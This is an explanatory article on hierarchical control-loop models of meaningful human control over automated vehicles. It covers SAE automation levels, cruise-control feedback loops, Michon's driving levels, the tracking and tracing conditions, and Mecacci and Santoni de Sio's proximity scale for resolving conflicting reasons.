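# Hierarchical control-loop models of meaningful human control in automated driving

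## The basics of driving automation, feedback loops and meaningful human control

Hierarchical control-loop models of meaningful human control describe how people control an automated vehicle, directly or indirectly, through nested feedback loops. In the innermost loop, a driver or a computer turns the wheel and works the pedals. Loops further out cover the choice of manoeuvre and destination. The slowest loops involve the engineers who design the car, the authorities that regulate it and the society whose rules they apply. Researchers, many of them at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, developed these models to identify who still controls a partly or fully self-driving car, and who among them can be held responsible for what it does.

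In an ordinary car, the driver decides to brake and the car brakes. If the car hits someone, the inquiry starts with the driver. Automation weakens this link between the driver's decisions and what the car does. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes a 2016 crash in which a driver died with the car in autonomous mode, after the system classified a large white truck ahead as part of the sky. Somebody had decided to sell the car, somebody else had decided to allow it on the road, and the driver had presumably switched the system on, but neither they nor the engineers had decided that the car should drive into a truck.

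Philosophers call this kind of situation a responsibility gap. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, trace the idea to Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that fair blame requires some ability to predict and control what happened, and that people can lose both abilities when machines learn. They distinguish four kinds of gap. In a culpability gap, nobody deserves the blame. In a moral accountability gap, the people involved cannot explain to others how the system behaved. In a public accountability gap, officials cannot explain to the relevant forum a system for which they are responsible. In an active responsibility gap, which can open long before any accident, people cannot carry out their duties towards the system.

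Some philosophers, including Simpson and Müller (2016) and Tigard (2020), have argued that artificial intelligence creates no responsibility gaps, or none that are new or important. Santoni de Sio and colleagues partly agree that the gaps are not new, because one of the causes they identify, the number of people and organisations behind any complex technology, predates artificial intelligence. A reader who agrees with the sceptics would still want to know who could have prevented a given crash.

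### Who steers, who watches and who takes over

The answer depends first on how much of the driving the car does. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. The current edition of its standard vocabulary, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), gives each level a new one-line description. Three tasks in these descriptions matter for questions of control.

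| Level | Who steers and sets the speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over in trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System does both | Driver, all the time | Driver, whenever needed |
| 3 | System, under defined conditions | System | Driver, after an alert or an evident vehicle malfunction |
| 4 | System, under defined conditions | System | System |
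| 5 | System, wherever a human could drive | System | System |

The "defined conditions" at levels 3 and 4 are the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances the system is designed for. Fernández Llorca (2021) explains in *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* that a level 4 system must be able to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", in effect a safe stop, when it reaches the edge of that domain. Waymo's driverless cars are a current example of level 4, and Božović (2026) starts from them in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* to ask what level 5 would require.

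A level describes the feature in use, not the car, so the same car can run at level 2 on the motorway and level 0 in town. Automatic emergency braking has no level because it acts only briefly, and the levels cover sustained driving. SAE reserves the term "automated driving system" for levels 3 to 5, whereas Santoni de Sio and colleagues also use it at levels 1 and 2, for any hardware and software that perform part or all of the driving.

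SAE's definition of a role matters more for the question of responsibility. The levels describe what the design expects of the driver, regardless of what the driver actually does. Someone who stops watching the road with a level 1 cruise control engaged still has the role of driver, and is neglecting it. The taxonomy therefore assigns duties regardless of whether people can perform them. This becomes awkward at level 3. Fernández Llorca lists among that level's known problems that it does not specify what should happen when the driver does not respond to a request to take over. He also proposes a simple allocation of responsibility, in which people are fully responsible at levels 1 and 2, share responsibility at level 3 and have none at levels 4 and 5. That is plausible for the people in the car, but it does not identify who is responsible for a level 4 car instead, which requires looking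 at people outside it.

SAE also leaves out decisions about whether, when and where to go and by what route, but the loop models include them.

### A feedback loop, with cruise control as the example

Cruise control contains every part of a feedback loop. The driver sets a target speed of 100 km/h, which engineers call the *reference*. A *sensor* measures the car's actual speed as 96 km/h. A *comparison* subtracts this from the reference, giving an error of 4 km/h. The *controller*, a small program, converts the error into a command for more throttle. The *vehicle* speeds up, the sensor measures again, and the cycle repeats many times a second. A hill or a headwind that pushes the speed away from the target is a *disturbance*.

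In the simplest design the controller multiplies the error by a fixed number, the gain. Suppose that 30 per cent throttle holds the car at 100 km/h on a level road, and that the gain is 2 percentage points of throttle for each km/h of error:

throttle (%) = 30 + 2 × (reference − measured speed)

At 96 km/h the rule sets the throttle to 30 + 2 × 4 = 38 per cent. On a level road the extra throttle brings the car back towards 100 km/h, and the throttle eases back to 30 per cent as the error shrinks. But on a hill that takes 38 per cent throttle to climb at a steady speed, the car settles at 96 km/h, because the rule supplies the extra 8 points only while the error stays at 4. Engineers solve this by making the controller also add up the error over time, so that even a small persistent shortfall keeps raising the throttle until the shortfall disappears.

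This is closed-loop control, in which the system measures its result and corrects itself. Without the sensor, and with the throttle fixed at 30 per cent, the control is open loop. The car still does 100 km/h on level road, but it slows down on the hill and nothing corrects the loss of speed.

Closing the loop helps little if the correction comes late. The loop delay is the time between a deviation and its correction. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 14 metres during a delay of half a second. Delay can also make the loop unstable. If the speed reading is five seconds old, the controller keeps giving extra throttle for five seconds after the car has reached its target of 100 km/h. The car overshoots, the correction for the overshoot is late too, and the speed swings above and below the target. A higher gain, which would make a loop with little delay more accurate, can make these swings grow.

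Control loops can also be nested. Adaptive cruise control maintains a distance to the car in front as well as a speed. If the desired gap is 50 metres and the sensor measures 40, the outer loop responds to the 10-metre shortfall by setting a lower target speed, perhaps 95 km/h. This becomes the reference for the inner loop, the ordinary cruise control described above. The inner loop compares the target with the current speed of 100 km/h, finds an error of −5 km/h and reduces the throttle. For nested loops to work well, the inner loop normally has to be much faster than the outer one. Otherwise the outer loop changes the target before the inner loop can reach the previous one.

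The models of human control extend this arrangement outwards, using the three levels of driving (strategic, tactical and operational) that the psychologist John Michon set out in 1985. This extension is attractive because a speed loop cannot test whether 100 km/h is a sensible speed for the road. That judgement has to come from outside the loop, as a reference that can eventually be traced to a person who had a reason for choosing it.

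### Meaningful human control

The idea of "meaningful human control" over machines comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention after launch. The campaign group Article 36 and others argued that humans, not computers and their algorithms, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and morally responsible for them. Many governments and scholars found the principle attractive, but according to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, nobody had a detailed theory of what it meant, so lawmakers and engineers could not derive rules or designs from it.

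Their own account starts from the claim that having a human in the loop is not enough for meaningful human control. A person who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light goes on is in the loop and affects what happens, but lacks the information and options to control it. Another person may have plenty of influence but misjudge what the machine can do.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their positive account of meaningful human control on the work of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who asked in 1998 when people are responsible for their everyday actions. Fischer and Ravizza set two conditions. First, the process that leads to the action must respond to reasons, meaning that strong reasons to act otherwise would change the outcome in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. Someone whose agoraphobia prevents them from going into the street to help a victim,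 even though they accept that it would be right to do so, does not meet this condition. Second, the process must be the person's own, which rules out brainwashing and similar manipulation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process through which people act, and apply both conditions to the human and machine together. This gives them two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, called tracking and tracing.

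**Tracking** requires the system to respond, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and machinery lie between a person and the final effect. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A system that tracks these reasons would change its behaviour if they changed, and would also register changes in the morally relevant facts. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a thermometer, whose mercury moves with the temperature but stays still when only the humidity varies.

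Good results alone do not prove tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but did so by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. An automated car could similarly pass a long series of road tests by responding to the wrong features. Since no sensor or learned model is perfect, they accept that somebody may have to set a threshold for how reliable the response must be.

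The tracking condition leaves open whose reasons count. One suggestion for cars is that the system should always follow the traffic rules and sometimes follow unwritten conventions between road users, but possibly not an individual driver's unusual interpretation of either. Designers can also improve tracking without changing the car. Separate cycle lanes, for example, remove the situations in which a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists would fail. These are substantial choices about values, and people who accept the condition can still disagree about whether a given car meets it.

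**Tracing.** The second condition concerns people's understanding. Its model is the drunk driver, who may be incapable of control at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of an earlier decision to drink before driving. With automated systems the trail may lead to a different person, such as a designer. The condition requires at least one human being, somewhere in the design or use of the system, who meets two requirements at once:

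- the person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have;
- the same person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects, given their role.

Tracing requires the same person to understand the system's limits and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Each group meets only one condition, which leaves a responsibility gap. The same gap can arise with a car if its engineers know that its cameras fail in low sun and rely on the driver to watch, while the driver believes that the car can cope.

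The 2018 definition does not settle how much actual understanding tracing requires. The phrase "in a position to understand" could be read leniently, so that having a manual in the car would be enough even if the driver had never read it. The 2018 paper applies the condition more strictly, arguing that a legal duty on commanders does not secure control if poor training leaves them without any sense that the machine's actions are theirs.

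A system can meet both conditions without being good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both tracking and tracing, and is plainly culpable. The tracking condition also differs from what control engineers call "tracking", which means keeping a measured output close to its target, as cruise control does with speed. This second sense is called *reference tracking*. A footnote in the 2018 paper states that its usage does not exactly match that of the transport field.

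Santoni de Sio and colleagues call meaningful human control "a control philosophy, not an operational control theory". Engineering looks at the causal connection between a controller and the thing controlled, while their theory looks at whether behaviour varies with people's reasons. A legislator can therefore count as a controller without touching any controls. Several people can have control at once, to different degrees, and Santoni de Sio and colleagues decline to say how much a person needs before they are responsible. They also use "system" more broadly than an engineer might, to include drivers, policymakers and traffic regulations as well as the vehicle. It is not obvious in advance whether such a theory can fit into a loop with sensors and error signals. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues report that critics had already complained that the concept was ill-defined, ignored the operational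 context and gave designers no concrete guidance.

### The Delft project

Much of the work on cars came out of one project, "Meaningful Human Control over Automated Driving Systems", which ran at Delft from 2017 to 2021. Its members were Filippo Santoni de Sio, Giulio Mecacci, Simeon Calvert, Daniel Heikoop, Marjan Hagenzieker and Bart van Arem. The team's philosophers worked on the definition of meaningful human control and its relation to moral and legal responsibility. Its behavioural researchers studied what drivers are able and willing to do once a system takes over some of their tasks. Its traffic engineers studied how to keep cars under such control in traffic that mixes human and automated driving, without making the road system less efficient.

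The loop models are part of the effort to connect these strands. Santoni de Sio and colleagues write that quantifying meaningful human control requires translating it from philosophical and behavioural terms into physical control formulations. They concede that notions such as responsibility will always be partly qualitative.

AiTech, another Delft programme whose members included van den Hoven, applied the 2018 conditions beyond driving. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, also members, used automated vehicles and the automated screening of job applicants as their two cases, and derived four properties that designers can work towards. One of them extends the operational design domain: designers should specify both the conditions in which a system *can* work and those in which it morally *ought* to.

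## Michon's three levels of driving as nested loops

John Michon introduced his three levels of driving in 1971, but later writers usually cite his 1985 review of driver models. Schaap (2012) describes the levels in *Driving Behaviour in Unexpected Situations*. Strategic tasks concern the whole trip, including the destination, means of transport, route, arrival time and whether to hurry or enjoy the ride. Tactical tasks are manoeuvres on the road and among other road users, such as overtaking, turning and keeping a distance. Operational tasks involve handling the car directly through the steering wheel, pedals and clutch. Michon's 1985 diagram also gave a time scale for each level: milliseconds for operational, seconds for tactical and "long" for strategic.

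Decisions normally pass downwards. The route determines which lane the driver needs and where to turn, and the turn determines the angle of the steering wheel and the pressure on the pedal. Information can also pass upwards and force a change of plan. Schaap's example is a driver who wants to turn left, finds the junction blocked and has to choose another route. On a slippery road, the driver has to forget the route and the desired speed for a moment and regain control of the car. Schaap presented this upward influence as a hypothesis that builds on Michon's work, and knew of little research on it. Tanida and Pöppel also propose a hierarchy whose levels connect in both directions, in which the driver returns to planned driving after dealing with a surprise.

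Each of Michon's levels has its own feedback, but Schaap points out that Michon did not specify how one level controls another. Anyone who draws the levels as nested loops therefore has to supply those mechanisms. Traffic engineering already had terms for such loops. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Cognitive Models* uses "inner-loop control" for control of the vehicle and "outer-loop control" for the thinking behind the trip.

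### Leaving the motorway in 2 km

Suppose a driver has an appointment at three o'clock and must leave the motorway at an exit 2 km ahead. Traffic keeps right, and the car is in the left of two lanes. It is travelling at 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second, so the exit is 67 seconds away. Lorries fill much of the right lane.

| Level | Reference | Measurement | Correction | Time between corrections |
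|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Arrive by three, using this exit | Position on the route, expected arrival time | Choose another exit or accept a later arrival | Minutes |
| Tactical | Be in the right lane before the exit | Gaps between lorries, distance left | Speed up, slow down or wait for another gap | Seconds |
| Operational | Follow the path into the chosen gap at the chosen speed | Position in the lane, heading, speed | Turn the wheel, press or release a pedal | Fractions of a second |

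Each reference comes from the row above it. If all goes well, the driver picks a gap, slows to the lorries' speed and moves 3.5 metres sideways in about five seconds. The driver makes many small corrections with the hands and feet, and the route does not change.

Suppose that a lorry closes the gap with 600 metres to go, just as the driver starts to move over. The driver steers back to the middle of the left lane. This changes the operational reference but not the tactical one, because the driver still wants the right lane and looks for another gap. With 150 metres left, the driver has five seconds, just enough for a lane change, but there is still no gap. No steering or braking can now safely achieve the tactical aim, so the correction has to come from the strategic level. The driver keeps the appointment but gives up the exit. If the next exit is 6 km further on, reaching it takes 3 minutes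 20 seconds, and driving 6 km back on local roads at 60 km/h takes another six minutes. The new plan therefore adds a little over nine minutes and gives the tactical level a new reference, to be in the right lane well before the next exit. A driver who stuck to the old plan would have to do something dangerous, such as forcing a way between two lorries or stopping on the motorway.

Michon used a similar case in a later conference paper, published in Haight, Hauer and colleagues (1988), *Contributions of the Invited Speakers*. A driver looking for the next exit has to overtake the car in front, then resumes the search. Michon was criticizing models that treat driving as a chain of stimuli and responses. Such models have no way to store the goal of finding the exit while the driver overtakes.

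The example leaves open how bad a trip must become before the driver changes the plan. Boer and Hoedemaeker, in *Modeling Driver Behavior with Different Degrees of Automation*, propose a rule. In their three-layer model, target values pass down to the operational tasks, and evaluations of performance pass back up. At the top, the driver weighs the benefits of the current plan against its costs:

benefit = w₁ × expediency + w₂ × pleasure + w₃ × thrill of driving

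cost = w₄ × risk + w₅ × workload + w₆ × breach of social norms + w₇ × expense

The weights w₁ to w₇ represent how much each item matters to this driver. A plan is good enough if its benefit exceeds its cost, so the driver does not have to search for the best one. If the plan fails this test, the driver considers other routes or, if there are none, manoeuvres that a satisfied driver would ignore, such as extra lane changes and overtaking. Boer and Hoedemaeker chose the simple weighted sums for demonstration and say that only experiments can establish how drivers combine these factors.

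Drivers must also recognise that something has gone wrong. Hale, Stoop and colleagues (1988), in *Theoretical Analysis and Models*, describe an Englishman living in the Netherlands who set off one evening on the left side of the road. When a car came towards him, he flashed his lights at what he took to be a drunk driver, and at least 15 seconds passed before he realised his mistake. In their model, drivers should switch to a higher level of thinking when a check fails or no familiar routine fits. (The model's levels run from automatic to deliberate behaviour, so they differ from Michon's.) The Englishman had the feedback he needed, but he read it as a sign of somebody else's error. At the motorway speed in the example, a car travels 450 metres in 15 seconds.

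### Why the inner loop has to be faster

The lane change can also show what happens when an inner loop is too slow. Imagine the steering as two loops. The outer one compares the car's position with the centre of the right lane and sets a sideways speed in proportion to the error:

target sideways speed = position error ÷ T_outer

With T_outer at 2 seconds, an initial error of 3.5 metres gives a target of 1.75 metres per second. The inner loop turns the wheel to bring the actual sideways speed towards that target. Let T_inner be the time it needs to close 63 per cent of the difference, the usual engineering measure of such a lag. Together the two loops behave like a weight on a damped spring, with a damping ratio of

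ζ = ½ × √(T_outer ÷ T_inner)

If ζ is 1 or more, the car moves to the centre of the lane without overshooting. That requires the inner loop to be at least four times as fast as the outer one.

| T_inner | Damping ratio ζ | Overshoot past the lane centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 1 | None |
| 2 s | 0.5 | 0.57 m |
| 8 s | 0.25 | 1.6 m |

A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. When the two loops are equally fast, the car overshoots the centre but stays in its lane. When the inner loop takes 8 seconds, the car ends up partly on the hard shoulder, because it is still moving sideways at a speed that suited an earlier, larger error.

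A pure delay is worse, because if the car matches each target speed exactly but late, the swings grow without limit once the delay exceeds π/2 × T_outer, or about 3.1 seconds here. In *Stability and Performance Analysis of Automobile Driver Steering Control*, Allen (1982) analyzed the stability of a more realistic model, in which the driver controls both heading and lane position, and derived limits on the driver's control settings. These limits depend on the vehicle's characteristics, so a way of steering that is stable in one car may be unstable in another.

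The same reasoning applies at the higher levels. If a navigation system switched between two exits every few seconds, the driver would keep starting lane changes and abandoning them. The strategic level in Boer and Hoedemaeker's model uses running averages of performance for the related reason that a stable judgement of the trip takes longer than a judgement of one manoeuvre. But an outer loop can also be too slow. A driver who misses an exit and needs four minutes to choose a new route will have passed the next exit too.

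An outer loop can also interfere with an inner one that works well on its own. Ward, Cooper and Strayer (2013), in *Hierarchical Control and Driving*, recruited 27 drivers and varied both the wind and the mental load. A second mental task made the drivers worse at holding their lane in gusty wind but better at it without wind. The researchers propose that practised steering runs in an automatic inner loop, which conscious attention disturbs, but that unpredictable gusts require that attention. Their outer loop is attention to steering, so the experiment does not directly test Michon's levels. Steadier steering also does not necessarily mean safer driving, and the researchers cite earlier studies in which distracted drivers reacted more slowly to unexpected events.

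### Donges's two levels and Hollnagel's four loops

Michon's operational level covers both steering that prepares for a bend and steering that corrects an error. The engineer Edmund Donges separated these in a two-level model that he published in 1978. At the guidance level, the driver sees the curve ahead and turns the wheel in advance, which is open-loop control. At the stabilisation level, the driver notices deviations from the intended path and corrects them, which is closed-loop control. A simplified version is:

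steering angle = a × curvature ahead + b × heading error + c × lane-position error

The first term is the anticipation and the other two are the correction. The open-source software foundation Eclipse illustrates this division with a side wind on a straight road. The curvature ahead is zero, so the anticipatory steering stays at zero while the wind pushes the car sideways. Only the closed-loop correction can bring the car back. It also makes up for the driver's imperfect idea of how the car responds.

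Anticipation depends on what the driver can foresee. In *Driver Behavior Models*, Donges (2015) therefore treats predictability as a principle of road safety, and looks for ways to use driver assistance where human abilities fall short of what the car, road and traffic demand.

Donges's distinction is most useful in emergencies. Markkula (2014) observes that most models of routine driving assume continuous correction with a delay of about 0.2 seconds, whereas typical models of near-accidents assume a single open-loop manoeuvre. In *Comparing and validating models of driver steering behaviour in collision avoidance*, Markkula, Benderius and Wahde (2014) fitted several models to data from truck drivers in a simulated near-crash on a slippery road and found that an open-loop manoeuvre best described the drivers' avoidance steering. A diagram that shows constant feedback at the operational level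 may therefore be least accurate in the seconds before a crash, which investigators will ask about.

In 1985 Michon called for a model that "enables control to switch from one level to the other". In *A Systemic Model for Driver-in-Control*, Erik Hollnagel, Nåbo and Lau object that this puts control on only one level at a time. A driver can hold the lane, overtake and watch the fuel gauge all at once. Their model, which came out of a project at Saab, has four simultaneous loops. Hollnagel later developed it into the Extended Control Model.

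| Loop | What it covers | Kind of control | Typical duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Holding speed, distance and lane position | Closed loop | Under 1 second |
| Regulating | Target speed, position relative to other traffic | Mostly closed loop, some anticipation | 1 second to 1 minute |
| Monitoring | Traffic, hazards, signs, the car's state and location | Closed and open loop | 10 minutes to the whole trip |
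| Targeting | Destination and criteria for the drive | Open loop | Minutes, mostly before the trip |

The loop called "tracking" is reference tracking, and a car can hold its lane perfectly without responding to anybody's moral reasons.

The durations in the table do not always increase from one loop to the next. Choosing a destination, an example of targeting, takes minutes, while monitoring may last the whole trip. Targeting is slow in the sense that drivers seldom do it. Hollnagel and colleagues also treat it as open loop, because drivers judge their progress towards a destination loosely and do not measure an error. So the highest level of the hierarchy may not strictly be a feedback loop.

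The four-loop model shows more clearly than Michon's how disturbances spread between levels. A new arrival time at the targeting level can lead to riskier manoeuvres at lower levels, and a safety system that intervenes at the tracking level can disturb the regulating loop above it. However, the model is qualitative and has no equations to predict the size of these effects. Its other innovation is to treat the driver and the car as one joint system. This suits cars that share the work with the driver, but it makes the person's contribution harder to identify.

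### The levels in SAE's definition of driving

SAE's standard uses Michon's three levels to define the driving task. Fernández Llorca explains that driving automation systems perform some or all of the tactical and operational tasks, and that the definition excludes strategic tasks. In the motorway example, a level 2 system could hold the lane and the speed, but the driver would still have to watch the lorries. A level 4 system would find the gap and change lanes itself.

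The missed exit complicates this boundary because a level 4 car that chooses a new route is performing a strategic task, which the standard does not count as driving. The 2018 edition allowed for such cases, noting that some advanced systems may automate timing, route planning and even the choice of destination, in line with purposes the user has defined. Fernández Llorca concludes that strategic tasks will always remain the user's, and that a car told to go to work will never decide to go to the beach. This is convincing for the destination but less so for the route, since a passenger who asks to go to the office has not decided whether the car should pass a school at closing time.

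### A sorting of tasks or a theory of control

Michon's later comments suggest that he meant the levels mainly as a way of sorting tasks. In his paper in Haight and colleagues, he called the division an "elementary form of task analysis" that had split driver research into manageable parts. He criticised Bötticher and van der Molen for building a detailed model with separate processing units at each level, which he compared to assuming that every step in a recipe corresponds to a distinct feature of the finished dish. A description of how a sensible driver behaves need not match the mental processes that produce the behaviour. He also thought feedback was too general a principle to explain driving, because it fits almost any activity.

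Michon preferred models made of if-then rules, which could learn from experience. In *Generic Intelligent Driver Support*, Michon and Kuiken (1992) grant that the feedback models of the 1960s predicted lane keeping and car following fairly precisely under ideal conditions, but reject them as a full theory of the driver. Their project, an electronic co-driver, used the three levels to organise its functions: navigation, collision avoidance, and control of speed and heading.

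Some evidence supports attributing the nested loops to Michon. In 1985 he asked for a structure that would move control between the levels. Schaap also classes the hierarchy as a functional model, one that describes processes, although Michon's own classification puts task analysis among the static, taxonomic models. Most plausibly, he sorted the tasks, wanted a theory of how control moves between them, and expected rules to provide it. Other people largely added the nested loops, so citing him does little to support them.

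Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, admit that it is unclear how far the three levels amount to a general notion of control, but they think it reasonable to treat each level as a form of it. In their paraphrase, a system is under an agent's control to the extent that it responds to the agent's plans, manoeuvres or operations. This describes a partly automated car well, since the software takes over the lower levels and the driver keeps the strategic one. But they object that this notion of control is too easy to satisfy. Software counts as in operational control whenever the car does what the software commands, which ignores the fact that only humans can bear responsibility. A person can count as in control just because the car follows their very general plan, even if they do not understand how it carries out that plan, and this allows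 dangerous mismatches between what people decide and what the car does.

A stricter use of loops would answer part of this objection. A passenger who chooses a destination and falls asleep has set a reference but is not measuring or correcting anything, so the strategic loop is open. Closing it would take someone who notices when the trip is going wrong and can still change it. But this does not answer the part of the objection about software, because a loop works the same way whether a person or a computer closes it. Hollnagel and colleagues' definition of control has the same weakness. Under it, the joint driver-vehicle system is in control if nothing unexpected happens or if it can avoid the unwanted results, whether the driver or the car avoids them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio therefore moved from the tasks of driving to the reasons behind them, and asked whose reasons the car should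 respond to.

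## The scale from proximal to distal reasons

To answer that question, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio built the *proximity scale*, which orders human reasons by how closely they influence what a system does. They based it on the philosophy of action, which studies what makes behaviour intentional and how people explain it.

### What the scale takes from the philosophy of action

The scale adopts two ideas from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). She distinguished opening a door intentionally, entering a flat with the intention of stealing, and intending to go to the cinema tonight, which lie at different distances from action. She also thought that people need the concept of intention mainly to make sense of behaviour, since physics can explain its causes better.

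Michael Bratman added plans, which people use to coordinate their activities over time and with others, and which they tend not to reconsider once made. The scale takes from Bratman the idea that a remote intention can govern nearer ones. Alfred Mele, summarising Bratman in 1992, supplied the terms *proximal* for intentions about the present moment and *distal* for intentions about the future.

Joseph Raz argued in 1975 that rules and norms are also reasons for action, because they structure people's nearer intentions much as plans do. This allows the scale to extend beyond the driver's own thinking. Donald Davidson discussed the "accordion effect", a label coined by Joel Feinberg. It usually means that people can stretch the description of an action to include its consequences, so that moving a finger becomes switching on a light. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio stretch the explanation instead.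 The driver's wish to leave the motorway is a good explanation of why a car steers right, but so are her wishes to get home, go to bed early and do well at work.

### Time, complexity and the people who hold the reasons

Distal reasons are usually further from the behaviour in time than proximal ones. They are also more complex, meaning that they break down into simpler reasons. The goal of getting home breaks down into choosing roads, carrying out manoeuvres and adjusting speed, as in Michon's hierarchy, while the intention to brake now does not normally break down further. Complex reasons affect the car's behaviour only through simpler ones.

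The scale is continuous, and only the relative position of reasons matters. Dividing it into classes is optional, but it helps show who typically holds which reasons and how the scale relates to Michon's levels.

| Class of reason | Example | Typical holder | Michon's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximal intention | Steer right now | Driver | Operational |
| Intention for a manoeuvre | Take this exit | Driver | Tactical |
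| Plan | Get home safely | Driver or passenger | Strategic |
| Norm | Keep to the speed limit | Lawmaker, road authority | None |
| Value | Protect people on the road | Society | None |

The last two rows are the main addition to Michon's hierarchy, which stops at one driver's plan for one trip. A later version by Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023), in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, also places the vehicle's designers between the driver and the road authority. Some evidence for linking reasons to holders in this way comes from *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), which uses expert interviews to support and extend the scale.

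People often hold a distal reason without any proximal ones. A train passenger, for example, may plan to reach a city by noon without having any intentions about acceleration or braking. On Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's account, a passenger in an automated car can therefore have some control without touching anything, provided the car responds to the passenger's plan.

The example of a vehicle on Mars shows why only relative distance matters. Someone on Earth intends to steer the vehicle away from a crater, and it responds perfectly, but about 14 minutes later. The intention is still the most proximal reason for the movement, because the plan for the day's drive and the purpose of the mission are more distal. Adding the same delay to every reason doesn't change their order.

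The example also shows how much the proximity scale differs from a control loop. A rover moving at 4 centimetres per second covers about 34 metres in 14 minutes, so a steering loop with that delay could put it in the crater. The delay would not change a reason's position on the scale, which has no sensors or error signals and does not indicate whether anyone could correct the vehicle in time.

Veluwenkamp (2022) points out that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio never define the proximity scale exactly. Mecacci and colleagues later called proximity an abstract and "fairly normative" unit of measurement. By "influence" they partly mean how directly a reason explains the behaviour, since a designer may have only a weak causal connection to what a car does years later. But time and complexity can rank reasons differently. The rule that cars must stop at a red light may be decades old, which makes it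 more distal in time than the plan a passenger made this morning for a day of errands, yet the plan is more distal in complexity. This matters mainly because Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use the scale to settle conflicts between reasons as well as to describe them.

### Two rules for conflicts

A car that responds only to proximal reasons can fail its driver badly. In the 2016 Tesla crash, the car would have obeyed the brake pedal but did not serve the driver's plan to arrive alive. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can sometimes mean *more* meaningful human control, if it makes the car responsive to plans as well as to pedals. Such a car needs a way of handling reasons that conflict, and they offer a simple algorithm as an example:

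1. Respond to a proximal reason only if no more distal reason conflicts with it.
2. Of the reasons that pass this test, respond to the most proximal.

They apply it to two fictional drivers. Lucy distrusts technology and drives herself home through thick fog. She cannot see a wrecked car blocking her lane. Her car beeps, cuts the engine and swerves gently round the wreck, and she then pulls over to see what has happened. John drives the same way with the autopilot on. His car steers round the wreck and begins to pull over. He knows he has a duty to help, but he is tired, so he grabs the wheel and presses the accelerator. The wheel and pedals stop working, the car parks itself with its hazard lights on, and a voice tells him to put on his safety vest and help while the car makes an emergency call.

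The algorithm produces these results because of the more distal reasons in each case. The last column shows what would happen if proximal reasons always took priority instead.

| The driver's intention | Conflicting, more distal reason | Distal reasons win | Proximal reasons win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucy wants to drive herself | None | She drives | She drives |
| Lucy wants to keep straight on | Her own plan to get home safely | The car swerves | The car hits the wreck, unless she sees it in time |
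| John wants to accelerate away | The legal duty to help | The car stops | The car drives away |

If the law banned manual driving as unsafe, the first row would change too, and Lucy could not drive at all. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio acknowledge that their algorithm favours safety and social rules over individual freedom, and that other policies could prioritise some proximal reasons. They also say they are not campaigning for cars like John's.

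The algorithm treats the two cases as more alike than they are. Lucy's car overrides her intention for the sake of her own plan, and she would agree if she could see the wreck. John's car overrides both his intention and his plan for the sake of other people. Many people would welcome the first intervention and object to the second. A policy that allowed only the first would have to consider whose reason was more distal. Letting drivers' plans override the law would not work, since it would also allow John to run red lights. The policy would have to distinguish between laws, which it could not do by their distance from the car's behaviour.

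The algorithm also selects only a reason, and another part of the system has to turn it into an action, because "get home safely" does not specify a swerve to the left or an emergency stop. Critics could add that a car cannot recognise reasons without something like human understanding. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio reply that responsiveness to reasons belongs to the whole system, and can come from the people in it or from clever design. For example, a speed limiter serves a lawmaker's reason without representing it.

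A harder case is a justified breach of the rules, such as when a child runs into the road and the driver can avoid her only by crossing a solid line into an empty lane. Mecacci and colleagues regard this kind of manoeuvre as acceptable and even desirable. Under the algorithm, the intention to swerve fails because it conflicts with the traffic rule, and the rule then fails because it conflicts with the value of protecting life. That value passes, so the car can swerve. If the engineers had put nothing above the traffic code, the rule would have passed and the car would have stayed in its lane.

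Even when the result is right, the driver's intention fails because it is tested against a rule that has itself failed. The obvious fix is to start at the distal end, discard each reason that fails, and test more proximal reasons only against those that remain. The intention to swerve then passes. Mecacci and colleagues' 2023 version of the algorithm seems to include this fix, since it compares people's reasons only with higher levels that conform to the levels above them.

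### Does distance justify authority?

When one person's reasons conflict, there is a good case for letting the more distal one win. People make plans partly to protect themselves from passing impulses, and plans as Bratman describes them would be useless if every new intention could overturn them. The case is weaker when the reasons belong to different people. A carmaker's ten-year plan to dominate its market is complex and remote in time, but it should not outrank a passenger's wish to brake for a child. A defender of the scale can answer that tracking concerns only the morally *relevant* reasons, and that the carmaker's plan is not one of them. But then a judgement of relevance has excluded the plan, and its position on the scale has played no part.

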